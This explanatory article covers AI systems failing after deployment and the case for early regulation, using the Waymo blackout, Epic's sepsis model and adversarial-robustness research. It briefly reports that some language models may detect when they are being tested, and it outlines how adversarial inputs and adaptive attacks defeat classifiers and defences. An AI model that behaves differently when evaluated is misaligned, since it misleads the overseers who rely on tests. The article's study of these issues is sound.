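# AI failures in use and the case for regulating early

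## What is the argument from AI failures to early regulation?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes fail in use after doing well in testing. Some researchers and officials conclude that governments should make binding rules for AI now, before scientists can explain or predict such failures. Arnold and Toner (2021) gave an early version of the argument in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They wrote that machine learning is powerful but fragile, that competition will push organisations to deploy it anyway, and that governments will act too late if they wait until AI is everywhere to deal with accidents.

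A small failure in San Francisco illustrates the argument. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city, and driverless taxis from Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, stopped at intersections with their hazard lights on. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but it occasionally sends remote staff a request for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution in its early days, and it had worked in smaller outages. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles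 at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event "a shot across the bow" and pointed out that the next emergency could be an earthquake.

### Basic terms

A deployed system is one that people use outside the developer's own tests, and it includes more than the trained model. For example, according to Waymo, its driving software handled most of the traffic lights that were out, but the remote staffing that supported it failed.

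A brittle system does well under familiar conditions and fails sharply under slightly different ones. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) describes brittleness as a rapid fall-off in performance once events push a system past the boundary of what it can handle. A system can reach that boundary through saturation, when current demands use up its capacity to respond and leave none for the next event. The blackout is a good example of saturation. Waits stay short as long as requests arrive more slowly than staff can answer them. Once requests arrive faster, the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts, and a procedure that coped with every smaller outage stops working quite suddenly.

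Robustness is the degree to which performance holds when inputs or conditions change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) distinguishes it from reliability, which means performing without failure for a given time under given conditions. A claim of reliability therefore applies only under those conditions. A system's operating envelope is the stated range of users, inputs and conditions for which its maker claims performance. Researchers have no single measure of robustness or reliability, and CSET's *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability* warns that a good result on one reliability metric does not establish broader reliability.

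An incident is an event in which the use of an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Databases and laws define the term differently, and an incident does not necessarily mean the software was defective. After an AI gun detector raised a false alarm at a high school in Baltimore County, school officials maintained that the product was working as intended, The Banner reported.

Ex ante regulation applies before harm occurs, through rules such as permits and compulsory tests, while ex post regulation imposes liability and penalties afterwards. Robotaxis in California already need permits from two state agencies. Regulators can withdraw a permit after an accident, as they did in 2023 when a car from Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian.

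### What a test score promises

Most current AI systems contain a model that developers trained from examples, whereas older software followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. The developers start with a large collection of data, such as photographs of road junctions with the correct labels, and a network whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with more than 100 expert contributors, explain that the model then applies the patterns it has learned to "new, similar data". How well this works depends heavily on how similar the new data is. A network can do well on its training examples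 by memorising them, so developers keep some examples out of training, called the test set, and score the finished model only on those.

If the model gets *k* of *n* held-out examples right, then *k*/*n* estimates its chance of getting the next one right, provided that the next one comes from the same source as the test set. For a model that scores 95% on 10,000 independent examples, the margin of error is about half a percentage point. The calculation gives no margin of error for examples from a different source, because it uses only the score and the number of examples and doesn't measure how far a street, a hospital or a user differs from the test data.

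Testing can miss rare failures even when nothing has changed. A model that fails an average of 3 times in 10,000 uses still has about a 5% chance of making no errors in 10,000 tests. At a million uses a day, that rate would mean about 300 failures daily. Accuracy scores also count all errors equally, however serious they are. In comments on draft NIST guidance, researchers at Princeton University noted that when AI agents (systems that take actions through software tools) are tested, standard accuracy metrics treat an answer in the wrong format the same as a deleted production database.

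For large language models, even the test data may not be separate from the training data. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that models can memorise published test answers, and that some may detect when they are being tested. Either problem makes the score a poorer guide to ordinary use.

### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument for regulating early needs five premises:

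1. Deployed AI systems fail in ways that their tests did not reveal.
2. Scientists cannot yet predict such failures or rule them out.
3. The resulting harm is serious, spreads quickly or cannot be undone.
4. Lawmakers can write useful rules without that science.
5. Waiting costs more than acting.

A few well-documented cases are enough to establish the weak form of premise 1, and the blackout is one. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general pattern, in which test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be afterwards. A regulator would also want to know how often tests miss something. To find out, it would need to divide the number of failures by exposure, the amount of use that produced them (miles, patients, tasks), and compare that rate with the earlier test results. Waymo's account gives a figure for successful crossings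 but not for delayed ones, so a failure rate can't be calculated from it even for this one day. A long record of systems failing about as often as their tests predicted would count against the premise.

Premise 2 is a narrow claim about extrapolation. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h, mechanics gives a reason to expect that it will do so at lower speeds. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that deep learning has no comparable theory linking tested inputs to untested ones. The paper concedes that nobody can rule out every failure of a bridge, and that drugs have side effects nobody can explain. If a method could predict a model's failure rate from a description of new conditions, and later use confirmed its predictions, it would refute the premise for that kind of system. If the best available forecasts repeatedly failed, that would support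 the premise.

If premise 2 were false, the case for regulation would still hold. It might even be simpler, since lawmakers could set a performance standard and test AI systems against it. Premise 2 supports the claim that regulators would have to act without such a test.

The blackout is weak evidence that the harm is serious (premise 3). Cars blocked streets, and Waymo paused its service, then resumed it a day later. The case is better evidence of how a failure spreads. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, a problem that testing one car at a time would not reveal. Copies of the same software also share the same flaws. In May 2026 Waymo notified the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, of a recall because its software might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. NHTSA's acknowledgement (2026) lists 3,791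 potentially affected units, and Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* gives the estimated share with the defect as 100%. Shared software can also speed up repairs. Three days after the blackout, Waymo announced that it was rolling out an update to the whole fleet.

Judging premise 3 properly would require records of deaths, injuries and losses, of the time between a first failure and its repair, and of how much of the damage could be compensated with money. If most failures are small, local and reversible, compensation after the fact may be enough.

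Premise 4 has some intuitive appeal, because people keep proposing rules that don't require a theory of neural networks. After the blackout, Koopman wanted regulators to demand proof that robotaxi companies could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup capacity for a catastrophic failure. Both favoured extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. These proposals don't show that such rules would work. Waymo already needed state permits in San Francisco, and the backlog formed anyway. Stanovsky and colleagues doubt that procedural rules can prevent harm if the tests they rely on predict little. But they propose compulsory human oversight of high-risk uses, which lawmakers could also require without such a theory.

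Evidence for premise 4 would be fewer or milder failures where a rule applies than in similar places where it does not. If companies produced more paperwork but failed just as often, that would count against the premise. So far the United Nations panel finds the evidence on how well governance instruments work in practice "thin", so the premise is plausible but mostly untested.

The argument probably depends most on premise 5, which is also the hardest to check. Bengio and colleagues and the UN panel both write of an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. A fair comparison would weigh the harm that a rule prevents during the wait against the cost of compliance, the benefits people lose while products stay off the market, and the risk of getting stuck with a bad rule.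 It should also count what people learn during the wait as a benefit of waiting.

Arnold and Toner think delay is harmful because old technology stays in use for a long time. Airlines and stock exchanges still run on COBOL, a programming language from 1960, and the models of 2020 could also stay in use for decades. Evidence that owners cannot repair or replace AI systems once they are widespread would strengthen this argument, while Waymo's quick update weakens it slightly. Premise 5 would also be weaker if lawmakers could not revise early rules, or if those rules kept out products safer than the ones already in use. Waymo claims that its cars have improved road safety over more than 100 million driverless miles. If that is right, a rule that keeps such cars off the road would also lead to injuries.

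### Three conclusions that people confuse

Even if all five premises hold, what they support depends on the kind of rule, and people tend to use the word "regulation" for three different conclusions.

The weakest conclusion is that governments should regulate something now. It doesn't specify what the rules should be, so people who accept it can still disagree about most of what matters for policy. A government could satisfy it by requiring chatbots to identify themselves as machines.

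A more definite conclusion is that governments should require reporting and testing now. Under this approach, called process regulation, companies must test, document and report, but the product can stay on the market. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) defends these rules because they help produce the missing evidence. The argument for them needs only a mild form of premise 5. Their main burdens are staff time and disclosure, and lawmakers can use the resulting reports to see where a rule needs changing.

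The conclusion that is hardest to justify is that governments should restrict deployment now through substantive regulation, which limits what companies may build or sell. The loss of Cruise's permit restricted one company after one accident. The oversight rule that Stanovsky and colleagues propose would reach much further, since it would effectively bar deep learning systems from making high-risk decisions without a person's approval. A restriction that broad is justified only if a strong form of premise 3 is true and premise 5 still holds after counting all the benefits that people would forgo.

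Confusing the case for compulsory reporting with the case for a ban can mislead both supporters and critics of regulation. Evidence that a diagnostic system fails unpredictably is a good reason to make hospitals report its failures, but much more would have to be true for it to be a reason to switch the system off. Showing that a ban would be premature does not weaken the case for compulsory reporting.

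### The main answers

People who favor acting early argue that the risk of protecting people too late outweighs the risk of imperfect rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres took this side in July 2026, when he told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Others want a well-supported account of the risk before lawmakers adopt any rule that is costly or hard to reverse. A third group would rely on existing law and liability. They argue that permits, recalls and lawsuits already apply to AI, and that anyone proposing a new rule should first identify a harm these don't cover.

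## Why do systems that pass their tests fail when conditions change?

A model is often used on data from a different source than its test data, such as another hospital or a later year. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. Some shifts do no harm, and some are much easier to notice and repair than others, depending on what has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

A system takes an input *x*, such as a patient's temperature and blood pressure, and tries to predict the correct answer *y*, such as whether the patient has a certain disease. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three kinds of shift according to which part of the relation between *x* and *y* changes and which stays fixed.

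Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that was trained on daytime images and then has to work at night. The night images are darker and have less contrast, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

In prior probability shift, also called label shift, some answers become more or less common, but each kind of case looks the same as before. During a flu epidemic, for example, a larger share of the people tested have flu, but their symptoms are the same as those of earlier flu patients.

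Under concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes, which can happen when people redefine a category. Doctors have used several definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so a patient who has sepsis under one definition may not have it under another.

Changes in the inputs are the easiest to notice. Software can detect that images have become darker before anyone knows whether the model's answers are still right. In a pure concept shift, the mix of inputs stays the same but the correct answers change, so somebody has to collect new correct answers and compare them with the model's.

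Real changes usually combine several kinds of shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that researchers have criticised the assumption of pure covariate or pure label shift as insufficient for common tasks. Several things changed at once for a chest X-ray system used at Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports that the system's F1 score fell from 0.831 in development to 0.653 at the hospital. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of abnormal scans that a system catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Abnormal scans made up 48.4% of the training data but 27.9% of scans at the hospital, and the mix of X-ray equipment also differed. Many of the abnormal scans that the system missed showed broken ribs or collarbones, which appeared in only 0.46% of the training examples.

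### What a lower base rate does to an alert

Suppose an alert catches 80% of the patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of those who don't (its specificity). The table shows the alert's results among 1,000 patients when the disease becomes rarer and nothing else changes.

| | 10% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
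| Share of alerts that are right | 47% | 14% |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 89.0% | 89.8% |

The model tells sick patients from healthy ones as well as it did before, and its overall accuracy rises slightly. But only one in seven of the alerts a nurse sees is now real, down from about half.

The same arithmetic probably explains part of the fall at Phu Tho. Suppose the system caught 83.6% of abnormal scans and correctly cleared 83.6% of normal ones in both settings. Its F1 score would fall from 0.83 when 48.4% of scans were abnormal to 0.74 when 27.9% were. So if the original score came from data with the same mix as the training set, the smaller share of abnormal scans could alone account for about half the drop.

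The accuracy of a sepsis alert from Epic Systems, whose patient-record software is common in the US, varies between hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared its performance in four health systems, at thresholds that would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each. The model wrongly flagged 4% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth in Cleveland, compared with 12% at Oregon Health & Science University. But alerts were correct less often at MetroHealth (20% compared with 26%) because sepsis was less than a third as common there.

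When only the base rate has changed, the repair is fairly simple. Statisticians can estimate the new rate, and staff can then move the alert threshold or at least learn how often an alert is now correct.

### A bound on the error

Learning theorists have tried to work out how much damage a shift can do. The classic result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the data behind training and testing the source, and the data in use the target. Then for every model in a given class, such as all networks of a certain design:

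target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source error is the ordinary error rate, which a test set estimates.

The divergence measures how different the source and target inputs are, based on how often models in this class disagree with each other about them. Each pair of models has one disagreement rate on source inputs and another on target inputs, and the divergence is twice the largest difference between those rates across all pairs. If two models disagree on 3% of daytime images and 15% of night-time images, and no other pair has a larger gap, the difference is 0.12 and the divergence is 0.24. Computing it requires inputs from both settings but no correct answers.

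The last term, λ, shows whether any one model could do well in both settings. It is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any model in the class achieves. It is large when the same inputs have different correct answers in the two settings.

If the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 12% and λ is 3%, the target error is at most 20%. This is an upper limit, and the actual error might be no higher than in testing.

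The proof compares the model in question, *h*, with the best joint model, *h\**. On the target, *h* can be wrong only where *h\** is wrong or the two disagree, so its error there is at most the target error of *h\** plus the rate of disagreement. The definition of the divergence implies that this rate exceeds the rate of disagreement on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, the models can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of *h\**.

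Nobody can use this result to certify a system for conditions from which no data exist. Estimating the divergence requires a sample of target inputs, and no such sample exists for an earthquake that has not happened. λ is harder to estimate because it includes an error rate on the target, and measuring that rate also requires the correct answers for those inputs. An engineer with a thousand unlabelled night-time images can estimate the divergence but still has to assume that λ is small.

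The bound is also weak in practice, because estimating the divergence from a sample adds a margin to it. Even for linear classifiers with 999 inputs, a million unlabelled examples from each setting leave a margin of about 0.68, though the error rate itself can't exceed 1. Modern networks are far more flexible, so the margin is larger.

Better mathematics would not remove the main problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a learner with labelled source data and unlabelled target data is not guaranteed to succeed unless the two sets of inputs are similar and some model in its class does well on both. Both conditions are still needed under pure covariate shift, where the inputs change but their relationship to the labels does not. A popular remedy is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the target data. The paper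 shows that this can greatly help on one task and do serious damage on another, even when the two tasks look identical to the learner.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws a similar conclusion for learners that have only source data. For example, a training set might contain only adults, in whom a high blood reading means disease. In children, a high reading might also mean disease, or it might be healthy and a low reading might mean disease. The training data are the same in both cases, so the learner produces the same model. Every child the model classifies correctly in one case, it gets wrong in the other, so in at least one case it must be wrong about at least half the children.

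Newer theory relaxes some older assumptions. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), for example, allows identical inputs to have different correct answers, as can happen in medicine. But its upper limit on error in the new conditions still depends on the error in the original conditions and a measure of the shift between them. Claims about conditions nobody has sampled must rest on other knowledge, as claims about untested crash speeds rest on mechanics.

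### Shortcuts

Training often produces models that make mistakes after changes people would hardly notice, and the bound does not explain why. One reason is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not in use.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a study by Winkler and colleagues of a network for diagnosing skin lesions. Doctors had drawn surgical markings around lesions they judged to be cancerous, and the network relied heavily on the ink. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the photograph did not show, so a model that ignored the ink would have scored worse on images from the same source. But in use, the network is supposed to help with the diagnosis before anyone has marked the lesion.

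A held-out test set cannot expose such a shortcut if it contains the same ink, and more data from the same clinics won't help. Developers need images from places where ink isn't linked to cancer, but they can't collect those on purpose unless they already suspect the shortcut.

### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, mainly studied a problem that can arise even when the data don't favour a shortcut. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with equally good test scores. Chance largely determines which model the developer gets, and the models may behave quite differently once conditions change.

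The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, infections at first grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. The rate is 0.3 if β is 0.5 and D is 5, but also if β is 0.4 and D is 10. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but the epidemic peaks with about 23% of the population infected at once in the first version and about 40% in the second. The researchers found pairs of forecasts that fitted the early data identically but had peaks orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the arbitrary value of D at which the fitting procedure started.

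They then looked for the same effect in neural networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. All of them were about 75.9% accurate on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers heavily pixelated the test images, the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its rank on the pixelated images.

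The pattern also appeared in systems closer to real use. Ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina varied more in accuracy on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. In another experiment, 100 language models all scored between 96.0% and 96.5% at working out which person a pronoun referred to. But they differed widely in how far they relied on gender stereotypes about professions: the correlation with the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

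These experiments provide limited evidence about the size of the problem. Pixelation cut the average accuracy of the 50 image classifiers from 75.9% to 19.7%, while the standard deviation between them was only 2.4 points. Nearly all of the loss was common to every classifier, so a better seed would have recovered very little. Some of the medical evidence is also weak. Among ten versions of a skin-condition model, the differences in accuracy within most skin types were consistent with sampling noise. However, changing the seed explores only a small part of the range of possible models, and the researchers describe their method as conservative.

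Because of underspecification, a model retrained by the same procedure, with the same test score, may still behave differently from the old version in unfamiliar conditions. Certifying the new version would therefore mean repeating the tests for those conditions too.

### Do more data and larger models close the gap?

By 2021 researchers had several benchmarks for shifts that arise without anyone deliberately damaging the inputs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNetV2, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) gathered ten datasets with realistic shifts, such as tumour images from new hospitals and wildlife photographs from new cameras. Models did substantially worse on the shifted data in all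 ten, and the methods then available for handling shift did not close the gap.

These results were more encouraging in one respect, because models that did better on the original test usually did better on the shifted one too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller and colleagues, 2021) found that the relation was often close to a straight line. This is compatible with the finding that test scores are a poor guide to how copies of the same network will perform under new conditions. The copies had almost identical scores, and a trend across models of very different quality can easily disappear within such a narrow range. Forecasting with the line requires labelled data from the new conditions to find out where it lies, and the relation was weaker for tumour images from different hospitals.

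D'Amour and colleagues also tested BiT, a larger model initially trained on about 300 million images. It scored 86.2% on the ordinary test, about 10 points higher than ResNet-50. The gains were larger on two other tests. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 52.0% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, and from 9.1% to 46.2% on images with severely altered contrast. Scale and broad data therefore helped a great deal, but they did not remove the problem. BiT still misclassified nearly half of ObjectNet, and copies of it varied more on the contrast test than copies of ResNet-50 did.

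Lohn (2020) argued in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that "brittle" is a misleading word for such systems in two ways. First, it implies that they do well on familiar data, but even there the best image classifiers of the time made more than one error in a hundred. A system that processes ten images a second would need 99.999997% accuracy to stay within one error per thousand hours, which is among the laxest failure rates in aviation standards. Second, Lohn found that performance fell gradually, not sharply, as inputs became less familiar.

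If that is generally true, operators would have some warning before a system became useless. Lohn's first point is less conclusive, because a well-designed system can combine several images or sensors and need not fail because of one wrong classification. A smooth average may also hide abrupt failures in particular cases, as with the rib fractures at Phu Tho.

More recent reviews suggest that medical AI still performs worse on new data than on familiar data, although the figures they cite are older. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 86 radiology algorithms, of which 81% were less accurate on data from outside. Most of the losses were smaller than 0.1 in AUC, but nearly a quarter of the algorithms lost at least that much. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than one without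 it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Another 2026 review, *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, describes a 2019 contest for diagnosing skin lesions in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% to 58.8% on more realistic images. It also cites a study in which dermatology systems did worse on darker skin, and additional training on suitable images narrowed that gap. Adding targeted data may be a more dependable remedy than simply adding more data, but it requires knowing what is missing.

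### The Epic sepsis model

The first version of Epic's sepsis alert, released in 2018 and adopted by hundreds of US hospitals, illustrates several of these problems. It was a regression formula, much simpler than a neural network, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that its coefficients were fixed. According to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*, the model was supposed to have an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

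The 2021 University of Michigan study *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model had an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers used, it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts in 6,971 stays, about 12% of which involved sepsis. It flagged only 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients such an alert is meant to help.

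Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures came from different definitions of sepsis. In IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news release from a health policy institute at the university, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. But the researchers thought its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes, was too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The Michigan result therefore suggests that a good score can measure something other than what doctors need, and is poor evidence that the model got worse when it moved to a new hospital.

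A later Michigan study suggested that Epic's old sepsis model relied on a shortcut. *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that the model was 87% accurate when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. Accuracy fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected doctors' own suspicion of sepsis. The model did use antibiotics as a predictor, and a prescription, like the ink on the skin lesions, is a good sign of what a doctor already thinks.

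Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had begun work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan study appeared. Version 2, released in 2022, uses the international consensus definition of sepsis. It replaces the regression formula with an ensemble of decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients.

These changes seem to have helped. Wong, Currey and colleagues calculated scores from both versions for 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and it did better at every site. Its alerts were right 13% to 26% of the time, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model. All four sites had tuned the new model beforehand, so the study can't show how it would perform without local tuning. Thresholds also did not transfer between sites. To catch 60%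 of cases, Michigan needed an alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. The comparison left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on such early scores. At Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases, a large share for which the model's scores should not be relied on.

### Drift after release

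Conditions can also change at a hospital where a model has already passed its tests. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the first Epic model around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of patients with alerts each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Total alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. At the University of Michigan, the hospital switched the alerts off after nurses complained that there were too many.

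The study did not measure whether the extra alerts were wrong, and Michigan had to make its decision without knowing. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts were probably justified.

A model can also change the data people use to judge it. Suppose an alert prompts a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics as a precaution. The 2026 study defines sepsis as a suspected infection, shown by both orders, together with signs of organ dysfunction. The alert has therefore made the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case, and the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, which makes a large effect less likely in their study. But they write that drift caused by changes in doctors' behaviour has "no standard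 solution".

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that test evidence is valid only while the conditions under which it was gathered stay materially the same. It says operators should keep monitoring a system in use and retest the affected parts whenever its model, instructions or tools change. But many US health systems install sepsis alerts without validating them on their own patients, and in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the 2018 version of Epic's sepsis model.

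## Why is it hard to make AI systems withstand deliberate attack?

Unlike the changes that made the sepsis alert and the chest X-ray system less accurate, an attack is designed to cause failures, so a low failure rate is much less reassuring. Even if a failure is too rare to show up in ordinary testing, an attacker can keep trying inputs until one triggers it. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, that input will work every time the attacker reuses it. Attackers can also learn from near misses, so they may need far fewer tries than a random search would.

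An adversarial input is one chosen to make a system fail. Average accuracy on ordinary data doesn't measure how many such inputs exist or how easy they are to find, so researchers treat worst-case performance as a separate problem.

### Many small changes add up

The best-known adversarial inputs are images that look unchanged to a person but get a different label from a classifier. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even a very simple model can have this weakness. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and picks a category according to whether the total is positive or negative. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The most effective choice is to raise every input with a positive weight by ε and lower every input with a negative weight by ε. The score then rises by

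ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 10,000 inputs and weights of size 0.01, a change of ε = 0.1 to one input adds only 0.001 to the score, but such changes to all the inputs together add 10. That would raise a score of −5 to +5 and flip the label.

If each input instead moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the increases and decreases mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.1, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. A system can therefore do well on images with random noise and still be easy to attack.

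Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on altered ones. They also altered each pixel of a photograph by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, which changed the label that GoogLeNet, a much larger image classifier, gave it.

One proposed explanation is that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around any given input. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the networks were less linear in adversarial directions than in random ones. In a linear model, a large number of inputs is still enough to create the vulnerability, but the full explanation for deep networks is probably more complicated.

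### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training reduces the average error on examples as they come. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed reducing the average error after an attacker has altered every example:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here *x* is an example, *y* is its correct answer, θ stands for the model's weights, and *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker adds a change δ from a set *S* of allowed changes, such as all those that alter no pixel by more than ε. E is the average over examples. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the allowed change that makes the model most wrong on each example. In the outer part, the developer picks the weights that minimize the resulting average error.

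Adversarial training solves this problem only approximately, because nobody can try every allowed change to the examples. At each step, a program searches for changes to the current examples that make the model perform worse, then adjusts the weights so that the model does better on the altered versions.

Mądry and colleagues tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Their network classified 87.3% of the unaltered photographs correctly, but only 45.8% under the most effective attack they tried. The same design with ordinary training classified 95.2% of unaltered photographs correctly, so adversarial training lowered accuracy on these by about eight points. Results for handwritten digits were much better, at 98.8% unaltered and 89.3% under attack.

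The protection also depends on choosing the right *S*. The digit network's accuracy dropped sharply when the changes became slightly larger than those it had trained on. A damaging change may also exist even when a search finds none. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues note in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) that attackers who adapt to a published defence can often get past it, even if its designers had reported no successful attacks.

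### Robustness with a guarantee

Other researchers have looked for certified defences, which come with a proof that no change to an input below a certain size can alter the model's answer. Proofs about a network's inner workings become impractical as networks grow. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided this difficulty with a method that works for any classifier, however large.

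The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each one, runs them all through the classifier and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose that the most common label has probability pA and that no other label has a probability above pB. Then no change to the original image smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the returned label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the certified radius R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or alter a thousand pixels by about 8 steps out of 255 each.

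The proof relies on the overlap between the clouds of noisy copies before and after the image is altered. If the alteration is small compared with σ, the two clouds largely overlap, so a classifier that gives one label to 99% of the old cloud must still give it to most of the new one. Cohen and colleagues showed that after an alteration of length *d*, the label's probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, this bound stays above one half until *d* reaches 0.5 × 2.33, again about 1.16. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

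The guarantee reduces accuracy and takes time to compute. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one smoothed version of ResNet-50 was 67% accurate, compared with about 76% for the ordinary ResNet-50s that D'Amour and colleagues trained. For 49% of the images, the label was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 3, that share fell to 12%, even with the best noise level for that radius. Certifying each image required 100,000 noisy copies of it and nearly two minutes of computing.

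A certificate also covers less than the word suggests:

- It guarantees that the label will stay the same, but the label may be wrong.
- It covers only changes within the radius. Turning a photograph slightly may make no difference to a person but alter many pixels by a large amount.
- It relies on a sample of noisy copies, so there is a small chance that it is false (at most 0.1% in these experiments).
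- The system can decline to answer when no label clearly wins, and an attacker may be able to force it to do so.

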